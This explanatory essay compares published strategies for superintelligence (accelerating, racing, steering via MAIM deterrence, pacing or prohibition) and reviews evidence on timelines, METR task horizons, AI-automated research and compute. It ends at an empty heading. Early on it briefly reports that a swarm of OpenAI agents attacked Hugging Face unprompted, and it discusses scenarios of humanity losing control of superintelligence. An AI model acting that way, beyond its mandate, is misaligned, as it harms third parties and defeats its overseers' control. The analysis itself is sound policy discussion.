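# Strategies for superintelligence compared: accelerate, win, steer or slow

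## What a superintelligence strategy is and the four main answers

A superintelligence strategy is a plan for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Governments, companies, research institutes and campaigners have published such plans since 2023. They disagree about whether and how soon anyone should build superintelligence, and about who should control it.

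Most of the authors expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, to come before superintelligence. Definitions of both terms vary. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, applies "AGI" to systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. It notes that some experts define superintelligence as outdoing the brightest individuals and others as outdoing humanity combined. American officials have lately been using "superintelligence" even more loosely. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, "SI" means AI in general, so the understanding it describes between Presidents Trump and Xi covers any military AI, superhuman or not.

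The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, counted in operations or chips.

### What separates a strategy from a forecast

A strategy needs a forecast of what will probably happen and when, as well as a goal, an account of the danger, a named actor and a course of action for that actor.

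Many well-known documents fall short of this. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement names a danger and a goal but doesn't say who should do what, which is probably why people with opposed plans could all sign it. The March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* went further and asked AI laboratories for a six-month moratorium. A moratorium is a halt to development above a stated level, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The letter's proposal is a strategy, though a minimal one, and the laboratories did not follow it.

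A fuller example is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His goal is to keep AI's benefits while giving risk prevention time to catch up. He sees danger in recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, so that progress may speed itself up) and in a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The actors are first the frontier companies, then democratic governments, then democratic and authoritarian governments together. The course of action starts with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company with employee-like access.

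In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh grants that debating policies one at a time, without an overall plan, works well if the intermediate goals are numerous and compatible, but doubts that they are. Whether a policy is useful often depends on the plan around it. Export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, especially to China, are an example. Someone who wants the United States to win a race values them because they widen its lead. Amodei values them because a lead gives the United States room to slow down. Someone hoping to bring China into a joint project may well see them as an obstacle.

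### The four answers

Supporters of accelerating think companies should build AI as fast as they can and leave safety mostly to markets, as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). They tend to favour open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run or alter them. Many also want preemption, a federal law that stops US states from making their own rules on the same matter.

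Those who want to win believe that the democracies, led by the United States, must reach superintelligence before China. They fear that whoever gets there first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The representative text is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

Steering means shaping who builds superintelligence and under what constraints. The best-known text on this strategy is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Its central proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Other authors propose steering through joint international projects or defensive technology.

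The slow answer is to hold back the growth of capabilities until alignment catches up. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The representative text is Amodei's essay, which calls for "pacing", or limiting the rate of capability gains without halting them. The strictest form of the slow answer is a ban by treaty. *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes a twenty-year moratorium of this kind and a plan for resuming afterwards.

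ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on the inputs to AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research, from rules that make companies hold a finished model longer before release. Only limits on inputs slow the growth of capabilities, so only they count as pacing. By that test, Anthropic paced itself in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining, the long initial phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

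### Two questions, and authors who mix their answers

Accelerate and slow are about how fast frontier AI should advance, while win and steer are about who should control it. An author can therefore combine parts of two answers without contradiction, as the most prominent authors do.

Amodei is the clearest case of someone who combines two answers, slow on pace and win on control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the industry must slow down during the most dangerous stretch of AI development, but he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains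 its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

President Trump instead pairs accelerate with win. VOA quotes him opposing any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. His government also restricts China's access to high-end chips, though it licenses some sales. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins."

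OpenAI's position is harder to classify. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how far AI may exceed people in intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes limits that would rise over time, with developers required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The proposal would limit how capable AI may be at a given time, whereas Amodei's pacing would limit how fast it advances. If a developer could not demonstrate the safeguards, the limit would amount to a conditional moratorium. On control, Altman and Brockman want a competitive ecosystem and reject a race with a single winner.

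Such mixtures may not work in practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example of safe practice, which pushes its competitors to race as well. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a leading company can raise other companies' standards but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mixed strategies can also cause diplomatic problems. Readers in Beijing have good reason to look first at the part of the slowdown proposal about control, and Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, took the proposal for an attempt to curb China's AI development.

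### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

Until 2026, most calls for restraint came from outside the frontier companies, but that year the companies' own executives began to write them. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is one example. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought its remedies were more worth reading than its warnings.

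- March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*
- May 2023: *Statement on AI Risk*
- June 2023: *Why AI Will Save the World*
- June 2024: *Situational Awareness*
- October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace*
- October 2024: *A Narrow Path*
- March 2025: *Superintelligence Strategy*
- July 2025: *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*
- September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*
- October 2025: *Statement on Superintelligence*
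- 26 January 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology*
- 12 September 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier*
- 29 September 2026: *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*
- 22 November 2026: *Superintelligence is Arriving*
- 30 November 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*
- 30 November 2026: *People must remain in control of the future*

### Sorting experts by what they predict

Others divide the field differently. Parikh counts five plans, and RAND, a US research institute, counts seven archetypes. Amadori and colleagues instead sort experts into three "doctrines" based on what those experts expect to happen.

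According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. It can easily neutralise its opponents' defences and may then maintain an unassailable world order. According to the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and probably goes extinct or is permanently disempowered. The replacement doctrine is a looser family of views in which AI takes over some or most of the tasks humans now perform, doing them faster and more cheaply. In these views, no state prevails over all the others, humanity survives, and people still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

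Believers in dominance and believers in extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators can keep control of it. Believers in replacement don't expect AI to become that powerful, so the question of control matters much less to them. This difference explains why the camps so often fail to address each other's arguments. Amadori and colleagues also infer that a state that believes in dominance might go to extreme lengths to stop a rival's AI programme, and that a state that believes in replacement would find those measures unnecessary and provocative.

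Amadori and Miotti work for ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Behrens and Alfour work for Conjecture, an AI company whose leaders have campaigned for the same cause, so they have a stake in the dispute. They cite selected public statements as evidence but don't count how many experts hold each view. This isn't enough to support their claim that virtually everyone who thinks superintelligence is feasible soon also thinks it would be uncontrollable unless alignment is solved.

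People also don't fit neatly into one category, as the authors admit. They place Amodei in all three, citing his writing on export controls under dominance, listing his 10–25% estimate of catastrophe under extinction, and saying that *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on AI's benefits, embodies the replacement view. A prediction also doesn't determine which strategy someone favors. Someone who expects the first mover to dominate the world might want to be that first mover, or might want a deterrence regime to prevent anyone from becoming one.

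### Sorting strategies by when they would work

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now wants a slowdown because he thinks circumstances have changed. In the forum post *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) try to spell out how the choice of strategy depends on circumstances.

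They compare three strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules give trustworthy developers a head start, which they use to build defensive AI and spread it widely. Under strategic advantage, the United States or an alliance nationalises its AI companies, formally or in effect, and races to a dominant position. A global moratorium slows or halts development above some capability level through international control of compute.

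The choice then depends mainly on two variables. One is alignment difficulty, which ranges from "current techniques will simply scale up" to "no system trained by deep learning can be made safe". The other is the number of years until AI can fully substitute for a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Their verdicts are roughly as follows.

| Years until such AI | Alignment easy | Alignment moderately hard | Alignment very hard |
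|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | Strategic advantage; a moratorium if extremely short | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 | Cooperative development | Cooperative development under close oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If alignment is nearly impossible, nobody will control a superintelligence, whoever builds it first, so racing is suicidal. If alignment is easy and time is short, the main dangers are misuse and hostile rivals, and there is no time to build institutions against either. If superintelligence is decades away, researchers may find safer methods and governments may learn to cooperate, so drastic action now would use up political capital too early.

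The table records three people's judgement. It is based on the assumption that the reader starts out indifferent between the strategies, which SammyDMartin and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. It leaves out accelerating because the exercise starts from the need to prevent a catastrophe. Pacing is also hard to place in the table because it is more than ordinary regulation and less than a halt.

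A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows which cell of the table the world is in, so it also matters how hard or risky it is to change strategy later, which the table leaves out. Cooperative development can turn into either of the other strategies. A race for strategic advantage is hard to call off because it destroys the trust that any agreement would need. Ending a moratorium is risky because chips may have kept improving in the meantime, and capabilities could jump. For this reason, SammyDMartin and colleagues treat cooperation as the default wherever there is time for it to work.

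They also rank the moratorium as the strategy that advocates would find hardest to get governments to adopt. They favour it when time is shortest, but a treaty takes time to negotiate. Parikh sets even narrower conditions for a successful pause, requiring that AI advance slowly enough for society to understand what is happening before a catastrophe, but quickly enough that people do not gradually get used to the danger.

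## Shared assumptions about timelines and computing power

The rival strategists disagree mainly about what to do next, and their views of the future are more alike than their proposals. Most of them think that very capable AI may arrive within years, that AI may soon do most of the research needed to improve it, and that compute is the scarce input a state can count and control.

### What the rival texts assume

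Aschenbrenner states these assumptions most fully in *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolates growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, and finds it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Huge numbers of copies would then make about a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He concludes that the United States must build the largest clusters at home and guard them.

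Amodei wants to slow down, but his assumptions are nearly the same. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer, and he described it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't tie *Superintelligence Strategy* to a date. Their deterrence regime is aimed above all at a state that hands AI research over to AI, and they want governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material.

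Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for prohibition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also decline to say when superintelligence will come. But their proposal relies heavily on limiting computing power. They suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, because nobody knows how few would be enough to build superintelligence.

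The case for accelerating depends least on these premises. Andreessen argues that AI will make people more productive and better off, which could be true whether superintelligence is three years away or fifty. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* does depend on compute, since it treats data centres, chip factories and power plants as necessary for American leadership.

The usual reasons for focusing on compute come from *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. Large clusters are hard to hide. Governments can count chips and restrict who gets them, which they can hardly do with ideas. Only a handful of companies can make advanced chips.

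### What task horizons measure

The best-known evidence on timelines comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its measure is the 50% time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve:

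P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, not that it works for five hours or can replace a person for an afternoon.

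The first five rows below come from revised estimates that METR (2026) published in January. The last row is a later estimate from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
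| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The measured speed of the trend depends on the starting year. In METR's January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the slowest of these rates the horizon grows less than fourfold in a year, and at the fastest about seventeenfold. If the 12-hour figure for February 2026 is right, a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would arrive in late 2027 at the fastest rate and in early 2030 at the slowest. Both dates fall "within years", but the later one would give governments about two more years.

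The widening intervals in the table show that the measure is approaching its ceiling. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could barely put an upper bound on its ability. The long tasks are also the least reliable, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to how it analysed the data. Fixing one modelling mistake had just lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

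Equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that they are, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons after GPT-4 probably required little improvement in ability for this reason. This doesn't apply to the growth during 2025, because the leading models had already passed the 30-minute mark.

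METR has since tried to raise the limit on what its evaluations can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents new evaluations with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so these failures are directly relevant to whether AI can soon do research alone.

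### Automated research inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to release evidence about their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

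OpenAI's specialists credited humans with most of the main ideas behind the company's recent GPT-6 models, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). However, one pretraining researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but doubted this would last. The company warned that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so the rising success rates may not be due to better models alone.

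Agents can also be poor value on harder problems. METR compared the cost of getting the same improvement from people and from agents in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents were cheaper than human labour only up to budgets of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The two best models sped up training by about 1 and 1.5 percent, starting from a version that volunteers had already heavily optimised.

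The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR's staff spent about eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, with the company's internal data and employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the benchmark result behind this estimate, a 1.9-fold acceleration with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports this figure along with METR's warning that it is uncertain.

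Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR has some claim to trust because it takes no payment from the companies, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that they give it access and free use of their models.

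The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the visible scores differently. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for it. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may well be true, but it would mean the main evidence is in the redacted pages.

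Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, on which the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The periods and models differ, but this is a much smaller acceleration than Anthropic's.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the broadest attack on the short timelines. He uses Google's and OpenAI's data on real work and applies a stricter standard, the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. That length is about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give figures 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from generally skilled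 programmers, and a specialist in the particular field can be up to ten times faster.

A forty-fold gap delays the forecasts but doesn't refute them. It amounts to a little over five doublings, which take less than two years if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply, so the gap is widening. If he is right, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI will do research on its own. But his claim relies on only a few months of data from one company and on an adjustment he made himself.

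AI progress can accelerate substantially without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Suppose that each unit of progress, fed back into research, produces g further units. The total is 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1 and grows without limit if g is 1 or more. In September, Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which means a g of 0.1 to 0.2 in this simplified sum. He allowed that he could be wrong, and he wrote before METR's Anthropic report, which points to a stronger loop. METR's staff saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, but said they had little confidence in that conclusion.

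### How far the forecasts spread

Anthropic had set a threshold for extra precautions, which it would reach when AI let it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in the latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed this threshold, a judgment based partly on the models it expects next.

Some forecasters shortened their timelines considerably in November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt now says the METR report moved him a lot towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that a company builds it within the next year. Their estimates are not independent, because both men work on AI safety and were reacting to the same partly redacted report.

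*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. In the scenario, a speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic comes in early 2027, so events are a few months ahead on that measure. They are far behind on the length of real tasks that AI can complete, by more than a hundredfold according to Naam's figures, and the AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though that target reflects the company's intentions as much as the likelihood of success.

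Forecasters have also been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she called her forecast much too conservative. On this evidence, it is unreasonable to rule out automated AI research in the next few years or to plan as if its date were known.

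### Who has the compute

Compute has grown quickly enough to justify the attention it gets. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing systems built since 2019. It found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their cost and power needs doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts, which makes a site like it hard to hide.

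The same dataset puts about 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion piece by Nicolas Miailhe, gives the same shares, plus about 5% for the European Union, without citing a source. Many others repeat these numbers, but the data behind them are limited. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners may disclose less than American ones. The data stop in early 2025. The shares are also based on where machines are located, and a Chinese company can rent machines abroad. An American lead is very likely, but a treaty or a RAND-style national plan would need better figures.

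The link between compute and progress is looser than the control plans imply. If METR is right that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, a cap on training runs alone would not have prevented the acceleration. But agents also need compute, and in October OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. A limit on total compute would therefore also restrain automated research, at least until better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

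### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that superintelligence is imminent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions stayed in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve quickly while products and adoption lag. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them, which took decades. Self-driving cars took many years to go from impressive demonstrations to public service, because developers had to learn from real roads while keeping accidents rare. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences.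 They also distrust benchmarks, since passing a bar exam is weak evidence that a model can do a lawyer's daily work.

They also doubt that greater intelligence brings control over the world. Power depends on access, resources and permission, and people can withhold these from a machine or use AI themselves to defend against it. More and more human work would consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

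They therefore recommend resilience, meaning that societies strengthen their defences and ability to recover so they can cope with harms nobody predicted. For instance, they would improve email filters and browsers to counter AI-written phishing before restricting models. They oppose efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they consider unenforceable and likely to create single points of failure.

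RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) expects the AI rivalry with China to be a marathon, in which the advantage goes to the country that puts AI to use most widely. It argues that national security circles wrongly picture a sprint, which the first country to introduce AGI wins within a few years. It proposes a national strategy for AI adoption.

Slow adoption across the economy is a weaker argument against the claim about automated research. An AI company can use its own agents without permission from a hospital or regulator, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at once. The sceptics have better evidence in METR's finding about judgment. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. If research depends on judgment that AI acquires slowly, the companies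 will face a delay similar to the factory owners'.

### Which strategies fail if change is slow

Deterrence by sabotage would fail worst, because a state that attacked a rival's data centres to prevent a takeover would risk war over a danger that did not exist. The race to superintelligence would also lose its purpose, because there would be no threshold that gave the first state to cross it a decisive advantage. Chips would still matter, since widespread use of AI takes a lot of computing power, but a government that spent everything on the largest training runs could fall behind one that helped its hospitals and factories adopt ordinary models.

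If change is slow, a twenty-year prohibition would give up large benefits and require intrusive monitoring for little gain in safety. Pacing would be a smaller mistake. It would delay progress by some months, and embedded evaluators would still produce the public evidence about AI that the sceptics want. The accelerators would be right about the benefits of building, but slow change wouldn't prove that markets can handle safety, since Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation is part of the reason that dangerous uses spread slowly.

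The opposite error is also possible. If a few companies automate their research within two or three years, better email filters and a national adoption programme would do little about a system that its own developers can't control. Resilience would still reduce some of the damage from misuse, but it would largely be too late to negotiate limits on compute.

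## Accelerate: build fast and leave safety mostly to markets

Accelerationists trust competition, customers and the courts to correct most of what goes wrong as companies hurry to build more capable AI. Investors and engineers worked out the theory, and its most powerful supporter, the Trump administration, accepts only part of it.

### The argument from growth

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that economic growth has only three possible sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Since rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He thinks everything good depends on growth, because people in a stagnant society end up fighting over what already exists.

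Andreessen also argues for markets. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he holds that buyers and sellers have the knowledge needed to run an economy, and that no central planner can collect it. He also cites an estimate by William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. By that estimate, a company that builds faster benefits the public far more than itself. But a developer may also bear only a small part of the damage from a serious accident, which Andreessen doesn't discuss.

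He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. He argues that any slowdown therefore costs lives, and calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder".

The manifesto says little about safety. Andreessen lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names for a campaign against technology, and offers a general method instead. People should test ideas in practice, and a seller whose product disappoints must improve it or leave the market. In AI, this would mean that a company releases a model, millions of users find faults that its testers missed, and the company fixes them before the next release. This is a good argument when the faults are ordinary, because no laboratory can foresee everything the public will try, and mistakes do less harm while models are weak.

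If AI becomes as useful as Andreessen expects, whoever controls access to it will have great power over everyone else. For this reason, he counts monopolies, cartels and central planning among his enemies, and prefers many competing developers to a few government-approved ones.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that makes the same recommendation on different grounds. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to May 2022, when a user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter. *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In a June 2022 post, which Know Your Meme reproduces, he described e/acc as a revolt by engineers against technocrats who wanted to be AI's "gatekeepers and controllers".

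*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* sets out the theory. Know Your Meme credits the text to Jezos and another pseudonymous writer, Bayeslord. Starting from thermodynamics, they claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and convert it to entropy, and that life is good at this and intelligent life is better. They regard capitalism as a further form of intelligence because it moves resources towards the organisations that find uses for them. In their view, accelerating AI means following the "will of the universe".

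Their case against central control relies on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, by which the average fitness of a population rises faster when fitness varies more within it. In the simplest version, type *i* makes up a share pᵢ of the population and grows at a constant rate wᵢ, and w̄ is the average rate. Each share then changes at the rate pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄), and the average improves at the rate

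dw̄/dt = Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)² = Var(w)

If a regulator makes every company do the same thing, the variance among them falls to zero and improvement stops. Jezos and Bayeslord add that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, and that corruption or error at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below. The mathematics is fine for a population in which failures die out and successes multiply, but it doesn't cover a failure that destroys the whole population.

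Andreessen is an ally of the e/acc movement and lists Jezos and Bayeslord first among his "patron saints". But he and the e/acc founders disagree about what acceleration is for. Andreessen says the machines work for people, who will always be their masters, and he hopes for a human population of 50 billion or more. The founders profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to leave biological bodies to reach the stars. If superintelligence replaced humanity, Andreessen would have to call it a disaster, but the founders would have little basis for doing so, provided the successors were conscious.

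A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls the accusation that accelerationists want people dead a smear, and suggests that the real dividing line is whether someone believes in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets".

They also differ over the state. Andreessen wants the United States and its allies to be technologically strong, because he thinks weak democracies lose to autocracies. The e/acc notes have no national programme, only a footnote about "network states" that would compete for members. Andreessen's version is much easier for a government to adopt.

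The argument from physics is the weakest part of the accelerationist case. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a commenter objects that a tendency of the universe isn't good merely because it exists, and complains that accelerationists respond by calling resistance pointless. But if resistance were pointless, there would be no need to push for acceleration. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge and the worry about concentrated power don't depend on the physics, so the policy argument can do without it.

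### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the country must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 federal actions in it, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. But the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding, and most of them need an agency to act before they take effect.

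The administration asks agency heads to review the Biden government's AI rules and revoke any that might hold back innovation, according to GRIP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race*. It also wants agencies to consider a state's AI laws when they award discretionary AI funding. This puts pressure on states without preempting their laws, though the administration also favours preemption.

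On energy, the plan would speed up permits for data centres, keep existing power stations running and connect new ones sooner, including nuclear and geothermal plants. Vance said in an interview with Michael Knowles, reported in Rambler's *Вэнс*, that China is ahead of the United States in AI only in its willingness to build new power capacity.

Under the plan, developers decide whether to release open-weight models, but the government encourages such models, mainly by helping start-ups and academics get compute. The stated reasons are that businesses shouldn't have to depend on a closed supplier and that American open models could become the world's standard.

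The administration wants more chip factories at home and stricter enforcement of export controls. It proposes checking the location of advanced chips to find out whether they have ended up in forbidden countries, and placing new controls on parts for chipmaking machines.

The US government accelerates at home by removing obstacles for its companies, and tries to win abroad by also using state power to sell American systems to friendly countries. The White House (2025) quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio calling victory "non-negotiable" and saying he wanted the world to keep running on American technology. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, finds that the administration treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security.

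The two halves partly conflict. Export controls and federal programmes such as the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, are the kind of central planning that Andreessen's theory condemns. Open-weight models cause the opposite problem, since a Chinese laboratory can download them as easily as an American start-up can. The plan also doesn't leave safety wholly to the market, since it recommends research into how models work and how to control them, and government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

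### The refusal to slow down

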